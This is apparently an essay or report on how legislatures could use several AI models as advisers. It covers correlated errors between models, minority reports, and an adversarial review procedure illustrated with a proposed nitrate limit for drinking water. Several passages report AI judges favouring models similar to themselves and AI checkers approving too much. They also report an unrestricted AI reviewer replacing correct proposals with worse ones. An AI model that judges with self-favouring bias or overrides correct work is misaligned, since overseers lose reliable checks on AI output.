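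More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer, size and, where known, underlying design. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

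Goel and colleagues also had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI judge comparing two briefings may therefore prefer the one with mistakes it would make itself.

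### Measurements from 2026

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors still overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs with trusted labels, each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two models are each wrong 8 per cent of the time with that correlation, the chance that both are wrong is

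0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

A second AI model's opinion is worth having, but it adds much less than it seems to when the two models tend to make the same errors. In this example, each model alone is wrong 8 per cent of the time, and because their errors overlap, an answer that both support would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the probability that both were wrong would be 0.0064, and an answer that both supported would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

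Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the main test of 1,000 cases, all nine agreed 319 times and were right in 90.9 per cent of those, so they all gave the same wrong answer 29 times. Changing the prompts or using more sophisticated ways of counting the votes barely helped.

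*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of unknown quantities. Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models' forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes.

| Source | Advice tested | Average correlation | Equivalent independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models comparing answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
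| Kohli | 9 models comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Spiro | 3 models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro's figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. He measured each error as the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. By this measure, two forecasters who said 50 per cent every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if every event was as unpredictable as a coin toss. Some of the correlation therefore reflects surprises that no adviser could have foreseen.

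Models also respond similarly to cases with no single right answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) gave 16 models 15 such cases and found that their responses varied about as much as 1.7 distinct voices would. A legislature that polled 16 models on a value judgement would therefore hear much less variety than the number of models suggests, though the 1.7 figure does not measure error.

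### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent right. A vote of all 15 got only 84.3 per cent right, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on 43 questions.

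Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong option. This figure covers all the failing models on a question, so it is not comparable with the rates for pairs. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and would be a reasonable choice for a legislature that did not know which model was best. But 15 independent models, each with the average accuracy of 74.6 per cent, would have produced a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. Because of shared errors, the vote achieved less than half of that possible gain over the average model.

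The 98.4 per cent figure is also less impressive than it looks. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, the chance that at least one of them would be right is

1 − 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 98.7 per cent

The figure alone therefore cannot show that the models' correct answers reflected collective knowledge of the law. On 22 of the 43 questions where the vote discarded a correct answer, no more than three models had chosen that answer, and some of them may have done so by luck. A bare list of minority answers would often include the correct one but, like a list of all the options, would not indicate which it was.

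### Telling a right dissent from a wrong one

Reporting minority answers keeps information that a vote loses, much as a human minority report does, but the reader still has to decide which dissents to believe. Some models were right and others wrong on 205 of the Colombian questions. The vote was right on 79 per cent of those, so a reader who always sided with the dissenters would do much worse than one who ignored them.

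*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to identify correct dissents. Three fairly small models from different developers answered 1,754 questions, debated for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5 per cent). The researchers then tested two ways of deciding when to overrule the majority.

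| Method | Times it overruled the majority | Correct overrulings | Share of right dissents recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 164 | 70 (42.7%) | 40% |
| Statistical classifier | 48 | 39 (81.2%) | 22% |

The classifier relied mainly on how the debate had gone, such as whether the dissenter kept to one position and offered new arguments. It raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, while GPT-4o lowered it by 1.4. The classifier's gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned its threshold separately for each set of questions, using the same predictions they then scored. It also needs past cases with known answers, which a legislature will not have for most policy forecasts.

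GPT-4o's record looks better if it only has to decide which dissents a person should read. Someone who checked all 686 splits would find a correct dissent in about a quarter of them. Someone who checked only the 164 that GPT-4o selected would find one in more than two-fifths, but would miss 105 other correct dissents. The strongest argument for a machine minority report is that it can direct scarce human attention without having the power to change the answer.

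The classifier's success also depended on the subject. It recovered 11 of 16 correct dissents on school mathematics problems without a mistake, but only 3 of 54 on commonsense questions. As in a debate, a dissent seems easiest to judge when it rests on claims that can be checked.

A legal citation should be checkable, but someone has to look it up. When models answered the Colombian questions in writing, only 53.2 per cent of the numbered laws and rulings they cited were correct. Nearly all the rest were real laws or rulings that did not support the claim. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 23.1 per cent for the worst model. An AI judge classified the citations, and human checkers agreed with it in 91 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

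Readers could also be too alarmed by a split. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 per cent of cases, though the majority is almost always right. The size of the split helps show how reliable the majority is, so a report that says only "the models disagreed" omits useful information. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right in 94 per cent of cases overall but in only 85 per cent of those that divide eight to six.

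AI models that check other models' work tend to approve too much of it, so a rejection is more informative than an approval. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested a rule that failed an answer if at least four of 14 AI checkers rejected it. Across the six systems assessed, the largest error was 2.8 per cent with this rule and 4.8 per cent with a simple majority. A research service could likewise hold back a briefing for human review when a few models object to it.

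### How to get a more independent opinion

Buying models from different developers helps little, though it is the obvious remedy and the one researchers have tested most. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. In the Colombian study, models with similar ability resembled each other more than models from the same company did.

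Adding weaker models increases independence because they make different mistakes, but they also make more of them. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent advisers, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of 300 questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0, a difference of only ten answers.

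Giving models separate evidence is more promising in theory, because it removes one cause of shared error. Several of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a resolution that the models had not received or a court ruling too recent for their training. Every model lacked the same document, so adding models could not help. Manrique and colleagues suggest basing answers on authoritative sources, but they did not test this, and the models would still not be independent if they all read the same source. For a pensions bill, a legislature could give one model the actuary's report and another the evaluations of similar reforms abroad. None of these experiments divided the evidence this way, so the benefit is still a guess.

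Assigning positions to models is useful for the arguments it produces. A model told to oppose a bill is even more predictable than an opposition party, so its arguments can count as evidence but its opposition cannot. He and colleagues gave their three models different roles, including a "Rigorous Auditor" and an "Intuitive Challenger", but the models also came from three different developers, and the study did not test the effect of the roles separately.

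Adding a person to a panel of AI advisers seems to add more independence than adding another model, though the evidence is indirect. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) reports that, in one dataset of software projects, the errors of statistical models (not language models) had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other, but only 0.31 to 0.34 with those of human estimators. Kohli's human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent advisers, about twice the figure for the AI panel. But Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

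The human forecasters in Spiro's study were also much more accurate than the models. Their combined Brier score was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. But they were experienced volunteers on a forecasting site, and the models had only each question's title and background, so the result does not show that an ordinary committee clerk would do as well.

A human dissenter who consults the same chatbot as everyone else may no longer offer an independent opinion. Spiro tested whether human forecasters had moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, and found no significant effect once he allowed for movement towards the truth. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it offers little reassurance. A legislature that wants an independent human opinion should ask for it in writing before the person sees the models' answers.

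## How could a legislature put machine advice through an adversarial procedure?

Suppose a parliamentary committee is considering a bill to cut the legal limit for nitrate in drinking water from 50 milligrams per litre to 6. The present limit protects babies from a rare blood disorder, but some studies suggest that nitrate raises the risk of bowel cancer even at levels far below that limit. The committee asks an AI system how much illness the new limit would prevent and what it would cost. The system replies that each year it would prevent 73 cases of bowel cancer and cost water suppliers $80 million.

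The committee and the costs are invented, but the health evidence is real. *Denmark to dramatically reduce limit for nitrate in drinking water* (Chambers, Prickett and Hales) reports that Denmark's governing coalition committed to this limit in 2026. An expert panel had recommended it and estimated that it would prevent about 73 cases a year (Timmermann, Hernández and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of the parametric value for Nitrate in drinking water*). For simplicity, the invented country has Denmark's water and cancer rates.

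A committee that wants someone to contest the AI system's answer has ten choices to make. The table lists a suggestion for each choice and the kind of support for it. None of the prototypes described below combines all ten suggestions.

| Choice | Suggestion | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question | The bill's sponsor and a leading opponent, together | A question worded to get the desired answer | Historical |
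| How to separate facts from values | AI systems estimate the risks, members choose between them | Value judgements presented as facts | Historical, from small trials |
| Who selects the systems | The research office, using a published test | Selection by the person advised | Theoretical |
| How to equalise evidence and computing | The same documents and budget for both sides | Victory for the richer side | Theoretical, with indirect experimental support |
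| How to check sources | A separate checker opens every source | Invented, misread or duplicated evidence | Experiments show the errors but have not tested the remedy |
| How long each side may speak | One short case and one reply | Victory for the longer or later text | Experimental |
| Who cross-examines | Technical staff working for each party | Omissions and overconfidence | Historical, with mixed results |
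| When to require a minority report | When a remaining dispute could change the decision | Pressure towards consensus | Historical and experimental |
| Who judges | Human analysts, who first record their views separately | Persuasive but wrong arguments | Experimental |
| What to publish | The whole record, with a one-page summary | Misleading summaries | Historical |

### Agreeing on the question

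"Illness" could mean several things. Timmermann and colleagues judged only the evidence on bowel cancer strong enough to set a limit, and called the evidence on low birth weight and preterm birth suggestive. An earlier review, *Drinking Water Nitrate and Human Health*, listed bowel cancer, thyroid disease and neural tube defects as the outcomes with the strongest evidence. An AI system that counts only cancer will leave out the other outcomes without saying anything false.

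The answer also depends on whose illness the committee asks about. In New Zealand, a study by the research institute ESR concluded that nitrate in water or food was "highly unlikely" to increase the risk of bowel cancer, according to Science Media Centre's *Cancer risk from nitrates deemed unlikely*. Its main reason was that water supplies less than a tenth of the average New Zealander's nitrate. Tim Chambers, a public health researcher, replied that earlier work had already found little or no risk to the average person, and that a detailed study of the 800,000 people who might be at risk would have been more useful. Both sides could have been right, because they were concerned with different groups of people. The dairy company Fonterra had paid for part of the ESR study, and Chambers's university post depended on a foundation's donation.

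The sponsor and the opponent should therefore write the question together before any system answers it. If they cannot agree within a week, the systems can answer both versions. This takes little extra effort with AI and avoids the kind of deadlock that stopped Minnesota's science court. Here the two members agree to ask how many cases of bowel cancer the limit would prevent each year and what suppliers would pay. They also agree to list other illnesses as uncounted.

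### What counts as safe

When a committee asks for a "safe" limit, the number it gets will depend partly on value judgements. Timmermann and colleagues fitted curves to a Danish study of 1.7 million people and estimated the nitrate concentrations at which bowel cancer would be 5 or 10 per cent more common than with no nitrate. The estimates were very uncertain, so the limit depends on how sure the public wants to be of staying below those concentrations. The table gives the limits in milligrams per litre.

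| Increase in bowel cancer to avoid | 95% confidence | 85% confidence | 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 3.2 | 6.1 | 11.9 |
| 10 per cent | 6.1 | 10.6 | 17.8 |

Timmermann and colleagues chose 6 and explained why, but an AI summary could easily present 6 as the point where water becomes dangerous. The systems should give members the whole table and let them decide how much risk to accept.

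Cost estimates can hide value judgements too. A German think tank calculated for Greenpeace that bowel cancer from nitrate in water could cost Germany €75 million a year in treatment and €66 million in indirect economic losses, according to *Greenpeace kritisiert versteckte Folgekosten von Überdüngung*. The think tank added €1.16 billion for lost years of healthy life, so almost nine-tenths of the total depends on the monetary value assigned to a healthy year. The advice to the committee should report the number of cases separately from their value in dollars.

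Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a prototype that makes such judgements visible. Language models play people with a stake in a policy and debate it. The system then assesses each proposal against several sets of values, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and reports any remaining disagreement instead of forcing a compromise. They ran it on new policy questions, on past debates (with web searches limited to earlier dates) and on altered versions of past debates, but report no accuracy figures. They also warn that the results are not a consultation with the population, so a committee using such a system would still have to hear from the groups the models play, such as farmers.

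### Choosing and equipping the two sides

The parliament's research office should choose the AI systems, because a sponsor could try several and keep the one with the most helpful answer. The office should use a published test, such as 50 old policy questions whose answers are now known. Each party could contribute questions, which would make it harder for any one party to skew the test.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, make a similar demand about AI simulations that predict how people will respond to a policy. They argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and that the official record should identify who made each important choice. They did not test these proposals. A determined majority could still appoint a friendly head of research, but it would have to do so in public, which is harder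 than quietly choosing a chatbot that suits it.

The office then draws lots to decide which system is assigned the case for the nitrate limit, and later repeats the exchange with the sides reversed. If the limit looks worthwhile only when one particular system produces the case for it, the result reflects differences between the systems more than the evidence on nitrate.

Using two suppliers lets the parliament carry on if one has an outage or withdraws a model. An open-weight model, which the parliament can run on its own computers, gives further protection. But a second supplier does little to make the errors more independent, so the parliament must get that independence from people and different kinds of evidence.

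Both systems receive the same documents and the same computing budget, and anything a lobbyist gives one side also goes to the other. Timmermann and colleagues sensibly consulted the lead author of the Danish study they relied on most, but an adversarial procedure would also question the researchers behind an Iowa study that found no link. Equal access cannot help when evidence no longer exists. Danish law requires researchers to delete registry data after a set period, so Timmermann and colleagues had results for only five levels of exposure and could not look for a threshold between them.

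### Checking sources first

Nitrate is a good test for a source checker because scientists report it in two ways, either as the weight of the whole nitrate ion or as the weight of only the nitrogen in it. *US drinking water quality* notes that the US standard of 10 milligrams per litre refers to nitrogen. Multiplying by 4.43 converts this to about 44 milligrams of nitrate per litre. An AI system that compared the American 10 directly with the proposed limit of 6 milligrams of nitrate per litre would make the US look almost as strict, although its limit is about seven times as high.

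Experts make this mistake too. Timmermann and colleagues first published their report on 9 December 2025, and a later review found that they had mixed up the two measures in places. They issued a corrected version on 7 January 2026 and said that their conclusions had not changed. The Danish Ministry of Environment and Gender Equality (2026) also published a copy with the changes marked in yellow, which is a good precedent for correcting machine advice. Even the corrected report has a table in which the 75th percentile is higher than the 80th, presumably because "85th" was mistyped as "75th", and a simple program could catch that error.

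The checker should also trace where each number came from. The panel's proposed limit and its estimate of cases both rest on the 2018 Danish study, as does an economic analysis that estimated a net gain of $302 million a year from a limit of 4. *Estimation of incidence and social cost of colon cancer due to nitrate* (van Grinsven, Rabl and de Kok, 2010) extrapolated from one Iowa study to 11 European countries. A briefing that cited the panel, the economic analysis and this paper would rely on only two studies.

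Checking sources is also the step that has a working prototype. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent drafts a document, a second compares it with the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to them. The third agent is in much the same position as a member of parliament. In the nitrate example, this agent might notice that the draft omits what suppliers would have to do to prevent 73 cases.

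The source checker found at least one unsupported claim in 381 of 733 documents (52 per cent). In one test, Waites asked for a literature review but supplied only a page of search results. The system invented themes at first, but by the fourth attempt it refused to make them up and offered alternatives. A completed project cost 29 cents on average.

The low cost is encouraging, but the results do not show how accurate the checker was. No independent person reviewed its verdicts, and it rejected about half the documents, as random verdicts would have done. Quality scores rose by an average of 25 points between first and final drafts, but some of that rise came from the system's rule of revising each draft until it scored at least 85. Waites used a single family of models, did not compare the system with a simpler alternative, and had it draft the paper about itself under his direction.

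### A short argument and a careful cross-examination

Each system writes a case of up to 1,000 words without seeing the other's, then one reply of up to 500 words. The limits are tight because further rounds added little in the experiments with AI critics, and longer texts swayed AI judges. Calculations go in an appendix that doesn't count towards the limit.

KITA AI requires an objection to quote the argument it attacks, and lets the objection stand if nobody answers it. Requiring quotation would have helped in the missile-defence debate, where experts often addressed different questions. But letting unanswered objections stand would reward a lobbyist for raising 40 at once, so each side should raise at most five and say how much each would change the estimate.

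Having to give a number makes it harder to manufacture doubt. Suppose opponents of the limit suggest that trihalomethanes, another group of contaminants in tap water, explain the extra cancers. A study in Spain and Italy adjusted for these contaminants, and its results hardly changed. The objection therefore barely changes the estimate, even if it sounds alarming at a hearing.

A better objection is that the panel may have overestimated how many people drink high-nitrate water. Timmermann and colleagues assumed that about 19 per cent of Danes had water with more than 3.9 milligrams per litre, and that half of those had more than 9.3. But the environment ministry said that 90 per cent of drinking water contained less than 5 milligrams per litre in 2024, according to Aarhus University's *Suddenly, our data became part of the political debate*. The figures may not be comparable, since one is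 a share of people and the other is a share of water. If half as many people are exposed as the panel assumed, the limit would prevent about half as many cases.

Technical staff working for each party then question both systems in writing. AI can also do the cross-examining. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that cross-examines opponents in competitive debates, and they report that expert debate coaches preferred its arguments and evidence. But a coach's preference shows how well a case would do in a contest, and the committee needs to know whether the case is true.

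A good questioner would press each side on the studies it favours. In the large Danish study, people with the most nitrate in their water had 15 per cent more bowel cancer than those with the least. The opponents' system cites the Iowa study in reply. Iowa's estimate for colon cancer was 3 per cent less, but the margin of error ran from 25 per cent less to 26 per cent more, so it is compatible with the Danish result. Its estimate for rectal cancer was 36 per cent less, with a range from 62 per cent less to 7 per cent more, which is harder to reconcile with the Danish figure.

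The supporters' system cites a newer Danish study that found 52 per cent more colon cancer among people whose tap water contained the most nitrate. The questioner should ask why the same study found no link when it estimated how much nitrate each person drank. One plausible answer is that people misremember how much tap water they drink, but members should still know that the result depends on how nitrate exposure is measured.

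### When the dispute survives

The office should require a minority report whenever a remaining factual disagreement could change the decision. The dissent has to come from a human analyst or from a system with no assigned side.

Suppose one of the office's statisticians thinks that nitrate does no harm below 9.3 milligrams per litre. The newer Danish study gives some support for this, because it found no clear trend at lower levels, although only about 2 per cent of its participants had water above 9.3. If the statistician is right and the risk above that level is 15 per cent higher, the number of cases that a limit could prevent is

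4,543 × (0.094 × 0.15) / (1 + 0.094 × 0.15) ≈ 63 a year

where 4,543 is the annual number of cases and 0.094 is the share of people with water above 9.3. A limit of 9 would then prevent as many cases as a limit of 6, probably for less money. That is worth a minority report, printed beside the main estimate where nobody can miss it.

Three human analysts judge the facts. They write down their estimates before and after reading the exchange, and only then discuss them. The committee makes the value judgements. AI judges have been too inconsistent to replace the analysts, but an AI system could identify which disputes deserve their time.

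An AI reviewer that is allowed to correct a draft directly may make it worse. Ali (2026) tested this in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* with two small models on 96 invented policy tasks, each with seven options. The reviewer had to ensure that the chosen option was the best of those that met a binding requirement. When its changes were unrestricted, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

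Ali then allowed a change only if the reviewer proved that the proposal broke the requirement and offered one that met it. Every correct proposal survived, and the reviewers were just as good at repairing proposals that broke the requirement. But in a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, the rule prevented the reviewers from improving many proposals that were acceptable but not the best. The tasks were synthetic and the models were much weaker than those a parliament would probably use, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. An AI reviewer could correct a wrong unit in the nitrate briefing after showing the source and the conversion, but its doubts about the Iowa study should go on the list of disputes instead.

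### What the committee would read

The specimen below uses the panel's evidence, while the costs, probabilities and forecasts are invented.

> *Question.* How many cases of bowel cancer would a limit of 6 milligrams of nitrate per litre prevent each year, and what would it cost water suppliers? *Agreed facts.* The country has about 4,540 new cases a year. In the largest study, people with the most nitrate in their water had 15 per cent more bowel cancer than people with the least. If nitrate caused the difference and the panel's exposure figures are right, reducing nitrate in the affected supplies to just below 6 would prevent 57 cases a year, and reducing it to below 1.3 would prevent 90. *Disputed: does nitrate at these levels cause cancer?* Two Danish studies and a plausible biological mechanism suggest that it does. A small Iowa study, which measured exposure differently, found no link.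 The analysts put the probability that it does at 60, 70 and 80 per cent. *Disputed: is there a benefit in going below 9?* One study found higher risk from about 4, another only above 9.3 (see the minority report opposite). *Disputed: the cost.* Supporters estimate $50 million a year because they expect suppliers to mix in water from cleaner wells. Opponents estimate $110 million because they expect many suppliers to need treatment plants. *Unresolved.* Cancer takes years to develop, so today's cases reflect water that people drank in the past. Nobody can reanalyse the original Danish data. The estimate leaves out birth outcomes and thyroid disease. *Forecast.* If the limit takes effect in January 2028, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of people will have water below 6 by the end of 2030, and a 60 per cent chance that suppliers' extra costs that year will be under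 $80 million.

The AI system's original figures of 73 cases and $80 million each lay in the middle of a wide range. Even if nitrate does cause cancer, preventing each case could cost between about $0.6 million and $1.9 million.

The forecast covers water and money because cancer cases would be a poor test. In a country with 4,543 cases a year, chance would typically move the annual total by about 67 (the square root of 4,543). This variation is nearly as large as the expected benefit, which would also take years to appear. The office should publish the score in 2031, as the Congressional Budget Office does with its own errors.

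The full record should include the rejected wordings of the question, the name and version of each system, the instructions, the documents, the exchanges and every correction. Technical staff from both parties should be able to attach a correction to the summary, so that nobody has to write to a senator as two members of the Pentagon's missile-defence panel did.

Putting both positions in the same paragraph makes it difficult to read only one, though no format can make members read the other side's case. The parliament should not pay for separate party versions. Members may still vote along party lines. When regional councillors in Canterbury, New Zealand, declared a "nitrate emergency" by nine votes to seven, some called it a political stunt, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Nitrates*. A shared summary would still give journalists and opponents something specific to ask about. Whether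 it would improve decisions is unknown. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger and Franch, 2026) reports that research on systems with several AI agents has mainly measured task performance and efficiency.

### How much scrutiny does a question deserve?

Every machine-generated briefing should have a source check, because source errors are common and checking takes little effort. The full procedure makes sense only when its likely benefit outweighs the time and money it requires. The benefit is roughly the chance that the procedure would lead to a better decision, multiplied by the loss that decision would avoid.

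Suppose the full procedure costs $150,000 in staff time. If the wrong nitrate limit would waste $30 million a year for ten years, even a 2 per cent chance of avoiding that mistake is worth $6 million. The same bill also sets the deadline for suppliers' annual reports. A bad deadline might cost $100,000, so a 2 per cent chance of avoiding it is worth only $2,000, and a source check is enough.

| Type of question | Example | Scrutiny |
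|---|---|---|
| Fact that someone can look up | How many supplies exceed 6 milligrams per litre? | Source check |
| Disputed fact with modest stakes | How often should small suppliers test their water? | Source check and one critique |
| Disputed fact that could change an expensive or irreversible decision | How many cases would the new limit prevent? | Full procedure |
| Value judgement | How much is it worth paying to prevent a case? | Source check of the facts, then debate among members |

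The full procedure should require somebody to identify evidence or an error that would change the estimate enough to matter. A dispute alone should not be enough, because a lobbyist can always create one. The research office would normally decide whether a challenge meets this test, but each party could insist on the full procedure for two questions a year. That would protect the minority from a research office that favours the government, without letting the minority hold up every bill.

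Delay is a serious objection, since opponents of a limit gain from every month of review. The World Health Organization's guideline of 50 milligrams dates from 1958. The WHO kept it in another update in June 2026, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *Hơn 80 tổ chức kêu gọi WHO xem xét lại giới hạn*. That November, 85 organisations asked for a review, according to NDTV's *WHO Urged To Review Drinking Water Standards Amid Nitrate Health Fears*. Denmark took six years to get from its first official review to a proposed limit.

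A six-week procedure is short by comparison, but if the limit would prevent 73 cases a year, starting it six weeks late would eventually mean about eight more people with cancer. The deadline should therefore be firm. If the two sides have not finished by then, the committee gets the unfinished record, with the open disputes marked, and the bill goes ahead.

The 2 per cent in these calculations is a guess. The office could replace it with a measured figure by recording, each time it used the full procedure, whether the final estimate differed from the AI system's first answer by enough to affect the choice. If that happened only once in 50 cases, and the change turned out to be a mistake, the office should go back to checking sources.
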